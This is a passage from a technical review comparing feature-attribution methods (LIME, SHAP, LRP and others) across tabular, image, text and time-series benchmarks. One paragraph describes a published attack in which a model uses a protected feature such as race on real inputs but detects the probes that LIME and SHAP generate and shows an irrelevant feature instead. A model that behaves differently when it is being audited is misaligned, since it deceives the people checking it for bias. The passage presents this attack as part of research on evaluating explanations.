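*OpenXAI* avoids the gap between data and model by using the coefficients of a logistic regression as the ground truth. Agarwal and colleagues trained such a model on each of eight tabular datasets and measured how well each method's ranking of the features matched the coefficients. They did not test LRP. The average rank correlations were:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Gradient times input |
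|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.895 |
| German Credit | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.122 |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Adult Income | 0.876 | 0.319 | 0.215 |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 0.981 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.920 | −0.053 | −0.006 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| Framingham heart study | 0.991 | 0.208 | 0.280 |

On German Credit, LIME looks almost perfect and SHAP looks no better than random scores. The settings explain most of this difference. Agarwal and colleagues switched off LIME's bins and had it sample small changes to the applicant's actual values, so it estimated the coefficients. KernelSHAP with a zero baseline instead estimates gradient times input and, as expected, the table's two right-hand columns are close on most datasets.

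German Credit is an extreme case because each possible category gets its own column, which expands the 20 features to 60 columns. An applicant has a 1 in the column for their own category and a 0 in the others. Exact SHAP with a zero baseline gives a score of zero to every column where the applicant has a 0, however large its coefficient, but the ground truth still ranks these columns by coefficient. With only 500 samples per explanation, random error probably determines much of SHAP's ranking of them.

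The result would reverse if the ground truth were the coefficient times the value. Gradient times input would then match it perfectly. LIME's order is almost the same as that of the coefficients, so its correlation would fall to about 0.12, which is what gradient times input gets now. As in the earlier linear example, the two rankings measure different things, so neither is wrong.

Integrated Gradients' perfect score of 1.000 on German Credit also depends on a software setting. In *OpenXAI*, the method omits its last step, which multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so its scores have the same order as the coefficients. With that step included and a zero baseline, it would rank the features of a logistic regression in the same order as gradient times input, and its score would drop to 0.122.

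*OpenXAI* also includes a test that needs no ground truth. The test adds small random amounts to the features that a method ranks highest and records how much the predicted probability changes. On the German Credit regression, LIME and SHAP both get 0.026, while random scores get 0.011. SHAP's explanations are clearly better than random on this test, even though their correlation with the coefficients is zero.

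On the other seven datasets, LIME also does better than SHAP on the perturbation test. But the test favors LIME, because the test's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same value Agarwal and colleagues chose for LIME's own samples. Rawal and colleagues identified this problem, in which a method and a measure share an assumption. LIME's lead on this test therefore only weakly supports its lead over SHAP in the comparison with the coefficients.

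### A transparent model of heart disease

A more flexible model can also be simple enough to read. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey to develop an explainable boosting machine that identifies people who have had a heart attack. This kind of model learns a separate curve for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features, and adds them up, so anyone can read off exactly how much each feature contributes. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models in the study.

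Bin Tareaf and colleagues ranked the features by their exact importance across the whole model and used Kendall's τ to compare that ranking with the ones from KernelSHAP and LIME. Kendall's τ is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
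| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, at every sample size | about 0.626 | 81% |

LIME's ten highest-ranked features overlapped with the true ten at a Jaccard index of 0.45, which means that about six of the ten were right. The paper instead describes LIME as getting roughly half of them wrong.

The paper reports results for up to 10,000 samples with TreeSHAP, which doesn't sample masks, so those samples must be respondents. The KernelSHAP samples are probably respondents too, in which case part of KernelSHAP's improvement comes from averaging over more people. The test would then show that its average ranking is nearly right, but not how accurate its scores are for any one person.

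More samples didn't help LIME, so its plateau must come from a consistent difference between the quantity LIME estimates and the ground truth. For a purely additive model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is the height of its curve at the person's value, minus the curve's average height. The ground truth is therefore very close to what SHAP is designed to compute. Without a penalty or bins, mask-based LIME would match SHAP on such a model, so the penalty or the bins could be part of the cause.

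Bin Tareaf and colleagues replaced categories, such as the respondent's state, with whole numbers before running LIME, which may have made its results worse. If LIME treated the state numbers as quantities, it grouped states only because their codes were close together. The study is good evidence against using LIME in this way to rank features, but it doesn't show which of LIME's settings was responsible for the poor results. It did not include LRP.

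### When the right answer gets a score of zero

LIME, SHAP and LRP can all miss important features even when the model is a simple Boolean function. Suppose a model computes XOR, returning 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0, and changing either input to 0 would raise the output to 1, so any reasonable ground truth would count both inputs as important.

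With a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0 at the baseline too. If SHAP adds x₁ first, the output rises by 1, and if it adds x₁ second, the output falls by 1. SHAP averages these changes, so x₁ gets zero, and so does x₂. LIME with equal weights also gives both inputs zero. LRP starts from an output of 0, so it has no relevance to pass back. Occlusion gives each input −1, because it removes only one at a time.

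The baseline causes this failure. If SHAP instead averages over all four combinations of inputs, the baseline output is ½ and each input gets −¼. Coding the inputs as 1 and −1 and keeping a baseline of zero also avoids the problem. If the model multiplies the two inputs, its output at (1, 1) is 1, and SHAP gives each input ½. The XOR images in *XAI-TRIS* use this coding, since each shape is either added to the background or subtracted from it. A benchmark that coded the same function as 0 and 1 could report that SHAP fails on XOR, even though only the baseline caused the failure.

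### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

Researchers can also know the right answer in advance by building a model that uses a single known feature. Rawal and colleagues repeated an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The attack produces a model that uses only a protected feature, such as race or gender, on real inputs, but uses an irrelevant feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. LIME or SHAP then ranks the irrelevant feature as most important. LRP runs the network only on the real input, so this attack would not affect it, though other manipulations might.

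Rawal and colleagues used these models to test measures for evaluating explanations. For ten combinations of dataset and attack, they checked whether each measure scored an explanation that named the protected feature above one that named an irrelevant feature. *OpenXAI*'s perturbation test failed in three of the ten cases. A companion test, which perturbs the features ranked as unimportant, failed in seven, so a measure can make the same mistake as the explanation method it is used to evaluate.

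Their own measure, AXE, made no mistakes. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar to the input on those features, and checks whether the model makes the same prediction for them. If those are the right features, the predictions should match. Because AXE uses only real cases, a model can't detect the test and change its behavior.

AXE scores tentatively support SHAP over Integrated Gradients for the diabetes patient whose body mass index got opposite signs from the two methods. SHAP's explanation scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. Each score is the share of the five most similar patients for whom the model made the same prediction, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one patient. AXE also ignores signs, so it can't show whether body mass index counted for or against diabetes.

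AXE treats suppressors as Clark and colleagues do. Suppose a classifier predicts whether x₁ − x₂ is positive, and x₂ again contains only noise. Predicting the classifier's output from cases with similar x₂ values would succeed half the time, no better than chance. Using cases with similar x₁ values would succeed about 75% of the time if signal and noise are equally strong. AXE therefore penalizes an explanation that ranks x₂ first, although the model depends on both features equally. It also gives full credit for a feature the model ignores if that feature is an exact copy of one the model uses. If a user is checking whether a loan model uses race, an explanation that names a close substitute for the feature the model actually uses could get a high AXE score.

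## Removal tests on images and 3D data

Ordinary photographs have no known correct explanation to compare against, so most comparisons on real images use removal tests, which take the model's own behavior as the reference. The most common, pixel flipping, comes from the 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues that introduced LRP.

### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

*Playing the Network Backward* includes a typical version of the test, for images of 224 × 224 pixels:

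1. Compute the attribution once, on the original image, and sort the pixels by score.
2. Replace the top 1% of pixels, about 520 of them, with the image's average color. Run the model and record the class score before the softmax.
3. Replace the next 1%, leave the earlier ones replaced, and record the score again.
4. Average the scores over the first 20 steps. A lower average is better, because it means that the top-ranked pixels mattered more to the model.

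Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the deletion and insertion tests in 2018. Deletion is almost the same as pixel flipping. Insertion restores the pixels instead, so a higher average is better.

The ranking of the methods can depend on how many features the test removes. The table below shows the output of the earlier model, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.8x₃, as its features are removed in the order given by basic LRP or by SHAP.

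| Features removed | LRP's order (x₁, x₂, x₃) | SHAP's order (x₃, x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first removal lowers the output more in LRP's order than in SHAP's. Over the whole curve, SHAP's order does better, with a smaller area (0.63 against 0.83 for LRP's). SHAP's order also does better on the insertion test, where a larger area is better (0.83 against 0.63).

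### Inputs the model never saw

A photograph with thousands of gray pixels scattered over it is unlike anything in the training data. If the class score falls, the model may have lost evidence it was using or may be reacting to the gray pixels themselves, and the test does not show which.

One response, proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, is to remove each method's top-scoring pixels from all training and test images, train a new model on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy falls. Gray pixels are then no longer unfamiliar input, because the new model was trained on them. But the test now evaluates the explanation using a different model from the one it explains. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first pixel all the credit. With that pixel removed, the new model learns to use the second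 and is just as accurate, so the test rates the correct attribution as uninformative. Retraining also requires a full training run for each method and each amount of removal.

The other reply is to fill in the removed pixels better. In 2022 Rong and colleagues published a test called ROAD (Remove and Debias), which replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the altered image look more natural and hides the outline of the removed region. That outline can reveal the class by itself, for example when the removed region is a gray patch in the shape of a dog.

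A removal test measures a model's sensitivity to one kind of change. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise clothing in small images where a colored square in the corner usually indicated the class. They then used a training method that encourages a network to rely on the clothing. When the link between square and class was strongest, the network came to rely more on the clothing, and the explanations highlighted it more. Yet the removal scores of all six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, got worse. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations' emphasis on the clothing had increased more than the network's reliance on it. Replacing pixels with random noise instead of the average color led to similar conclusions, so the choice of replacement probably didn't cause the worse scores.

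The objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies to LIME and KernelSHAP, because they rely on masked images. If anything, a removal test that uses similar images should favor them over LRP.

### Seventeen methods on three kinds of data

The largest comparison of this kind is LATEC, a benchmark by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics on three kinds of data:

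- images: ImageNet photographs, retina scans and aerial views
- volumes: 3D medical scans of adrenal glands, organs and blood vessels
- point clouds: faces and everyday objects, each stored as a set of points in space

Each kind of data has three datasets and three network designs, two convolutional and one transformer. Some methods work only on some networks, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network. The 378,000 scores average 50 per combination.

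Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity, meaning how concise an explanation is. Klein and colleagues combined each metric's scores across datasets and networks, then ranked the methods separately on each metric. Averaging a method's eleven faithfulness ranks gives the following, where 1 is best:

| | Methods ranked | LIME | KernelSHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
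| Images | 17 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Point clouds | 14 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 9.4 |

All three methods do badly on images. If the eleven metrics had ranked the methods at random, a method's average rank would be 9, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. LIME and KernelSHAP are more than three standard deviations worse than that, and LRP is more than two. All three are also among the less robust methods, with average robustness ranks of 14.5 for both LIME and KernelSHAP and 11.2 for LRP.

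SHAP methods appear at both ends of the image ranking. DeepSHAP has an average faithfulness rank of 4.8, and Expected Gradients (GradientSHAP) has one just under 6. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point in many situations, and advise against expecting one SHAP algorithm to perform like another.

On point clouds, LIME has the best average rank of the 14 methods and LRP the worst. The evidence is weaker here because LIME's lead could be chance. Random ranks would average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. LIME's average is 1.9 standard deviations better than that, and one of 14 methods could easily do that well by chance. The recommended Expected Gradients averages 8.0, in the lower half of the list, so Klein and colleagues' description of it as consistently among the best for faithfulness does not hold for point clouds.

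Klein and colleagues link LIME's improvement on point clouds to the smaller number of inputs. A point cloud in their tests often has 1,024 points, while an image has about 50,000 pixels. They add that on images and volumes, LIME and KernelSHAP depend heavily on how the user groups pixels into features, which is slow to tune for each input. The number of inputs is a plausible explanation, but they did not test its effect separately, for example by using the same objects with more points. It is consistent with the results on small clothing images, where LIME and SHAP often had high removal scores even before steering.

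The volume results need a correction because three of the eleven faithfulness metrics produce identical rankings of the methods, mostly in the order the table lists them. These rankings probably come from ties or failed calculations. Without those three metrics, the average ranks on volumes are 11.0 for LIME, 10.6 for KernelSHAP and 12.3 for LRP, out of 17. This puts LIME and KernelSHAP somewhat below the middle, which matches the paper's own description better than the full table does.

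Ranks also do not show whether the method in 17th place is far behind the others or only slightly behind. LATEC compares methods only with each other, so a low rank does not show that a method is worse than random scores.

### When metrics for the same property disagree

All eleven faithfulness metrics are supposed to measure the same property, but they often rank the same method very differently. These are some of the ranks on images:

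| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Deletion | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Insertion | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| IROF, which removes whole superpixels | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| ROAD, which fills holes from their surroundings | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Sufficiency | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Sufficiency checks whether inputs with similar explanations get the same prediction, without removing any part of the input. LRP ranks first of the 17 methods on sufficiency but second to last on ROAD, so a study that used only one of these metrics would reach a very different conclusion about LRP's faithfulness than a study that used only the other.

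ROAD also ranks the three methods in the opposite order from pixel flipping, so LRP's lead over LIME and KernelSHAP depends on which test is used. The filler may be the reason, but ROAD also counts correct predictions instead of averaging the class score, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

The size of the removed pieces also affects how methods rank. Grad-CAM and two related methods, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, all produce coarse heatmaps. They rank in the top three on IROF but only 11th to 13th on pixel flipping.

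Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks vary less across metrics than random ranks would. The ranks of KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients varied less in a large majority of cases, but those of Occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT did so in only about 27% of cases. No single dataset or network design explained the disagreement between metrics. KernelSHAP's poor result on images is therefore one of the better supported findings in LATEC, although its ranks are consistent partly because the metrics overlap. Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion are so similar that their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

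The robustness metrics also include an outlier, continuity, which ranks LIME fourth and KernelSHAP fifth on images. The other five robustness metrics rank both methods 16th or 17th.

The three complexity metrics agree with each other, but Klein and colleagues doubt that they measure what people find simple. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so a few bright pixels scattered over the image count as simpler than one solid region. LRP ranks first on all three, and Expected Gradients last. Klein and colleagues suggest that LRP puts its scores on very few pixels and leaves out others that matter, which would make it look simple but unfaithful. They did not test this explanation of the ranks separately.

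### A tuned comparison on photographs

*Playing the Network Backward*, the 2026 paper that describes LRP as a game, also compares methods on photographs, and LRP does far better there. Its authors' institutions include the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, where LRP was developed. The paper proposes a new method, a modified alpha-beta rule, but it did worse than standard LRP rules on pixel flipping.

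The study used three networks trained on ImageNet: the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Its photographs came from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-exact outlines of the objects. For each method with a declared set of options, the study tested every option on 50 validation images, for a total of 2,021 configurations. It then ran the chosen settings once on 565 test images and calculated 95% confidence intervals.

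LIME and KernelSHAP each ran at one fixed, untuned setting with 80 superpixels. LRP's gamma rule had 15 candidate settings on ViT-B/16 and 30 on the other networks, and the LRP results below use the settings that gave the best localization on the validation images.

| Network | Method | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Patch removal (lower is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
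|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LRP | 6.64 | 4.45 | 0.30 | 0.873 |
| | KernelSHAP | 7.50 | 5.14 | 0.90 | 0.961 |
| | LIME | 7.68 | 5.38 | 0.94 | 0.897 |
| | Gradient | 8.08 | 6.03 | 1.29 | 0.361 |
| VGG-16 | LRP | 10.07 | 5.01 | 0.52 | 0.692 |
| | KernelSHAP | 12.82 | 6.14 | 0.99 | 0.954 |
| | LIME | 12.62 | 5.79 | 0.85 | 0.972 |
| | Gradient | 10.96 | 6.47 | 1.21 | 0.738 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP | 4.53 | 3.94 | 0.63 | 0.842 |
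| | KernelSHAP | 5.81 | 4.73 | 0.92 | 0.965 |
| | LIME | 5.99 | 4.76 | 0.92 | 0.926 |
| | Gradient | 5.91 | 5.03 | 1.45 | 0.556 |

(Removal scores are comparable only within a network.)

LRP beats KernelSHAP and LIME on both removal tests for all three networks, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. On ViT-B/16, for example, the pixel-flipping intervals are 6.44 to 6.83 for LRP and 7.35 to 7.65 for KernelSHAP, where lower is better. LRP's gamma rule takes 0.08 seconds per image on that network, making it more than 80 times as fast as KernelSHAP. The order was the same on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, where LRP scored 2.37, KernelSHAP 3.03 and LIME 3.21 on 2,743 test cases.

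LRP beat LIME and KernelSHAP even without tuning. At a fixed reference setting that was not selected on the validation images, its alpha-beta rule scored 6.97 on ViT-B/16, 9.49 on VGG-16 and 4.71 on ResNet-50, better than both methods on each model. Tuning LIME and KernelSHAP, for instance with smaller superpixels, might still have narrowed the gap.

KernelSHAP filled hidden superpixels with the image's average color, as the removal tests did. This should have helped KernelSHAP, so the choice of filler can't explain LRP's lead either.

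Pixel flipping puts superpixel methods at a disadvantage, which accounts for part of the gap between them and LRP. On VGG-16, even the noisy gradient beats LIME and KernelSHAP at pixel flipping. Both methods beat the gradient in the patch test, which removes squares of 39 × 39 pixels, larger than the average superpixel. LRP still leads the patch test, so the use of superpixels does not explain its whole lead.

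Both removal tests ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores. They therefore remove a region with a large negative score early, even if the score correctly marks it as evidence against the class. Removing it then raises the class score, which counts against the method. The gamma rule shrinks negative scores, which may have given it an advantage. This can't fully explain the result on ViT-B/16, because the epsilon rule does not favor positive evidence and still scored 6.88.

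The noise column gives the largest relative change in the scores over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image. The gamma rule is much more stable than KernelSHAP and LIME, but other LRP rules are not. With the epsilon rule, the change was 1.17 on VGG-16 and 1.25 on ResNet-50, larger than with KernelSHAP or LIME. Part of LIME's and KernelSHAP's instability may come from the superpixels, since noise can change the segmentation as well as the scores. The study did not separate these causes.

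KernelSHAP clearly beats LRP on all three networks only in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring point lies on the object. All the pixels in a superpixel share one score, so KernelSHAP's highest-scoring "point" is typically a region of about 1,000 pixels, and the test counts a hit if any one of them touches the object. The result is therefore weak evidence that the methods are complementary, with LRP better at finding what the model uses and KernelSHAP better at finding the object.

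*Playing the Network Backward* reports two corrections, one that draws a single pixel at random from the highest-scoring region and one that averages every heatmap over the same grid of 16 × 16-pixel squares before scoring it.

| Pointing game | LRP (gamma rule) | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, original scoring | 0.873 | 0.961 | 0.897 |
| ViT-B/16, one random pixel | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.693 |
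| ViT-B/16, common grid | 0.968 | 0.903 | 0.786 |
| VGG-16, common grid | 0.908 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| ResNet-50, common grid | 0.958 | 0.912 | 0.844 |

On the common grid, LRP does best on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, and the three methods perform nearly equally well on VGG-16. KernelSHAP seemed good at finding the object mostly because its scores were coarse.

### Why the two studies rank LRP differently

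The two studies agree on the average order of the three methods in pixel flipping. LATEC ranks LRP 14th, KernelSHAP 15th and LIME 17th, and the 2026 study also puts LRP first of the three, with KernelSHAP ahead of LIME on two of three networks. The studies disagree about how LRP compares with other pixel-level methods. LATEC ranks the gradient ninth and Integrated Gradients tenth, well above LRP, whereas LRP beats both on every network in the 2026 study.

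That rules out the feature unit as the main cause, because LRP, the gradient and Integrated Gradients all score single pixels. The number of metrics doesn't fully explain it either. LATEC averages eleven faithfulness metrics and the 2026 study uses only removal tests, but LRP scores worse than the gradient even on LATEC's pixel-flipping test alone.

LRP also doesn't need a long search for good settings to beat the gradient, since the fixed alpha-beta rule did so on all three networks. Poor settings could still have hurt LRP in LATEC, where Klein and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset by looking at the heatmaps. They checked whether reasonable changes to the settings would alter the ranking, but only for the five top-ranked methods, which did not include LRP.

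The choice of rule is the most likely cause for transformers. Klein and colleagues used the z-plus rule on transformers, and they report that LRP's ranks differed strongly between convolutional networks and transformers, especially on 3D data. They recommend a different relevance-based method for transformers. The 2026 study did not test z-plus, but it did test the gamma rule, which approaches z-plus as γ grows. Raising γ from 0.1 to 2 on ViT-B/16 worsened the pixel-flipping score from 6.40 to 6.64. This change is in the expected direction but far too small to put LRP behind the gradient, which scored 8.08.

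Both studies used epsilon and gamma rules on convolutional networks, so the cause there must be something else. It may be EfficientNet, which only LATEC includes and which multiplies activations together, an operation that LRP's standard rules do not cover. It may also be the data, since two of LATEC's three image datasets are retina scans and aerial views. Both are conjectures. Both groups have published their code, so someone could test the remaining explanations by running LATEC's LRP settings on the 2026 study's ResNet-50 and photographs.

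## Comparisons on text, time series and tables

A movie review may have 200 words, a medical record 20 columns and a recorded heartbeat a few hundred time points, all far fewer than the 50,000 pixels of a photograph. LIME and KernelSHAP need more masks as the number of features grows, so they might do better on such data than in the removal tests on images. Only some results fit that expectation, and most studies leave out one of the three methods, usually LRP.

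### Two tests on text

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, compared LRP with a variant of LIME but did not include SHAP. They wanted tests that don't need human annotation, because people mark the words they would use themselves to classify a text. For example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics, but the human annotator didn't mark it.

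In their first test, Poerner and colleagues joined random fragments of different documents and had a network classify the result by topic or, for Yelp reviews, by sentiment. An explanation counts as a hit if its highest-scoring word for the predicted class comes from a document of that class. With only two sentiments, a word picked at random would be a hit about half the time. They trained five networks on each collection, one convolutional and four recurrent or partly recurrent.

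The other test uses grammar. A network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. An explanation counts as a hit if the word it ranks highest is the subject, which is "link" in "the link provided by the editor above". A looser version also accepts "editor", because it is singular too. The looser version matters because a network can predict the verb correctly from a noun other than the subject, and an explanation that ranks that noun highest is then faithful to the network.

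Standard LIME deletes scattered words, which disturbs networks that depend on word order. The LIMSSE variant instead runs the network on 3,000 random fragments of one to six consecutive words, then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the words in each fragment. LRP used the epsilon rule and treated the gates of recurrent networks as fixed weights.

LIMSSE performed best on the test with joined documents, while LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent across both tests. The length of LIMSSE's fragments is a likely reason that it was less consistent. A fragment of six words is usually long enough for a word to reveal the topic. In a long sentence, though, the subject may be so far from a competing noun that no fragment contains both, so LIMSSE cannot show which one the network follows. LRP doesn't have this limit because it explains the network's run on the whole sentence.

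LIMSSE's win is weak evidence for standard LIME. Unlike standard LIME, LIMSSE has no kernel that gives more weight to samples close to the original, and a six-word piece of a 300-word review is about as far from the original as a sample can be. Both tests also score only the top-ranked word, so an explanation could get a perfect score even if it ranked the remaining words at random.

### What long prompts cost

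Prompts for language models can have thousands of tokens. LIME and KernelSHAP fit a regression with one coefficient per token, so they need at least as many masked prompts as tokens. If a model takes half a second to process a 4,000-token prompt, using three masked prompts per token would require 12,000 runs and take an hour and 40 minutes. Three per token is optimistic, since Tan and colleagues found that LIME's scores on photographs were still unstable with more than 30 masks per superpixel.

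AttnLRP uses one forward and one backward pass, so it would take 1.5 seconds if the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass. But LRP needs more memory, because it stores every layer's activations for all 4,000 tokens.

Users who still want LIME or KernelSHAP can score larger units, such as sentences. For a prompt with 100 sentences, 300 masked prompts (three per sentence) take two and a half minutes, but the scores no longer show which word in a sentence mattered. Short fragments in the style of LIMSSE also save time. 12,000 fragments averaging 3.5 tokens contain 42,000 tokens, compared with 48 million for full-length masked prompts. But fragments can't show how a question at the end of a prompt depends on a fact near the beginning, and such dependencies are often the reason for a long prompt.

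GradientSHAP's running time falls in between. It needs one gradient per draw, and the number of draws need not grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Fifty draws would take 75 seconds. For a hosted model that returns only its outputs, though, masking is the only option, however long it takes.

LRP may be the only practical method of the three for scoring single words in a long prompt, but that is not evidence that its scores are more faithful.

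### Time series with all three methods

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, ran LIME, SHAP and LRP together on ten datasets, including heartbeat recordings. They used a small convolutional network, a recurrent network and, where available, a deeper ResNet-style network from earlier work. For each explanation, they took the time points with scores above the 90th percentile and changed the series there in one of four ways:

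- Zero sets those points to zero.
- Inverse replaces each value by the maximum minus that value.
- Swap reverses a short stretch that starts at each point.
- Mean replaces the stretch by its average.

The swap and mean tests are meant to detect networks that respond to slopes and patterns as well as single values. The table gives the normalized fall in accuracy, averaged over the datasets, and a larger fall is better.

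| Network | Scores from | Zero | Inverse | Swap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| | LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| | Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Recurrent | LRP | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| | SHAP | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| | LIME | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| | Random | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
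| ResNet | LRP | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| | SHAP | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| | LIME | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| | Random | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

LRP does better than SHAP in three of the four tests on the convolutional network. SHAP does better in all four on the recurrent network and in three on the ResNet, where the fourth is a tie. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that SHAP works robustly on every network, while LRP depends on the architecture. The table supports this, but it doesn't show the spread over the ten datasets, so the small gaps on the ResNet may be due to chance. The researchers also don't name the SHAP algorithm they used.

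The inverse test is nearly useless on the convolutional network, where random scores do almost as well as SHAP. Inverting any tenth of the points apparently disrupts that network so much that the choice of points hardly matters. On the recurrent network, accuracy falls by exactly 0.00 in all four tests of DeepLIFT, another method in the study. Changing random points does lower that network's accuracy, so DeepLIFT's scores were probably missing or all equal.

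LIME does worse than random scores in eight of the twelve comparisons. Schlegel and colleagues blame the large number of features and LIME's linear model. The linear model is a weak explanation, because KernelSHAP fits one too. The number of features is more plausible, since LIME scored every time point separately. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management* (2023) treats this as a mistake and groups neighbouring time points before running LIME or SHAP, a step LRP does not need. The groups are either windows of equal length or stretches where the values stay close to their average.

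The test may also have put LIME at a disadvantage. Suppose LIME gave nonzero scores to only ten points of a 500-point series, as its limit of K features allows. The 90th percentile of its scores would then be zero, and the test would change at most ten points for LIME but about 50 for the other methods. Accuracy would fall less for LIME even if those ten points were the right ones. This is a guess, because Schlegel and colleagues don't report LIME's settings.

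### When the replacement decides the winner

*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023) compared three SHAP algorithms with occlusion and gradient methods, but not with LIME or LRP. It counted how many predictions changed after the test replaced the top-scoring parts of each series. These are the percentages when the replacement is a local average, for single time points and for whole subsequences:

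| Dataset | Replaced | KernelSHAP | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | points | 48% | 48% | 48% | 56% |
| FordA | subsequences | 48% | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| FordB | points | 49% | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| FordB | subsequences | 95% | 64% | 70% | 43% |
| ElectricDevices | points | 89% | 89% | 91% | 59% |
| ElectricDevices | subsequences | 94% | 99% | 97% | 58% |

KernelSHAP does much better than the other two SHAP algorithms on FordB when the test replaces subsequences, and about as well when it replaces points. On ElectricDevices, it does slightly worse than GradientSHAP in both versions of the test. Occlusion is the best method on FordA but the worst on the other two datasets.

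Some of these ties probably reflect a failure of the test. On FordA, replacing single points changed between 1,743 and 1,746 of 3,601 predictions for six of the seven methods, which is closer agreement than six different rankings should produce. The replacement probably pushed almost every series into the same class, whichever points were chosen, so the count would be the number of series that started in the other class.

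In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), lay evaluators judged LIME and SHAP explanations of a forecasting model. They seemed to prefer LIME's, but by a negligible margin.

### Disturbances in the power supply

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) tests explanations on a network that recognises 15 types of disturbance in mains voltage, such as sags (brief drops) and harmonics (distortion of the wave). The recordings are synthetic, so the exact position of each disturbance is known. Each recording has 640 measurements covering ten cycles of the wave.

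The study compared plain occlusion with LIME and KernelSHAP on 300 recordings and left out LRP. Occlusion set one full cycle of 64 measurements to zero at a time. LIME and KernelSHAP scored blocks of 16 measurements, with 128 masks each.

| Measure | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score inside the disturbance | 0.669 | 0.754 | 0.635 |
| Overlap of the top points with the disturbance | 0.715 | 0.639 | 0.621 |
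| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.294 | 0.293 | 0.338 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.450 | 0.451 | 0.457 |
| Window correlation | 0.220 | 0.052 | 0.025 |

Chen and colleagues' method has the best deletion and insertion scores, 0.263 and 0.461. It averages occlusion maps over 100 sampled versions of the network, which takes 7,400 runs. Plain occlusion is level with LIME on both tests, so the paper's claim that occlusion-based methods dominate on faithfulness isn't right. Its claim that KernelSHAP trails on all criteria is also wrong, because KernelSHAP has a better insertion score than LIME and plain occlusion.

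Occlusion's clearest lead is in window correlation, but that measure is biased toward it. The measure compares a window's score with the drop in probability when the experimenter zeroes that window alone, which is exactly how occlusion computes its scores. Surprisingly, occlusion still reaches only 0.22. One possible reason is that the study made all scores positive before evaluating them, so a window that lowers the probability counts the same as one that raises it.

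The lead in overlap may come from the size of the window. When Chen and colleagues shortened their method's occlusion window from 64 to 16 measurements, the overlap fell from 0.716 to 0.632, slightly below LIME's 0.639. The two methods may therefore not differ in overlap at the same block size.

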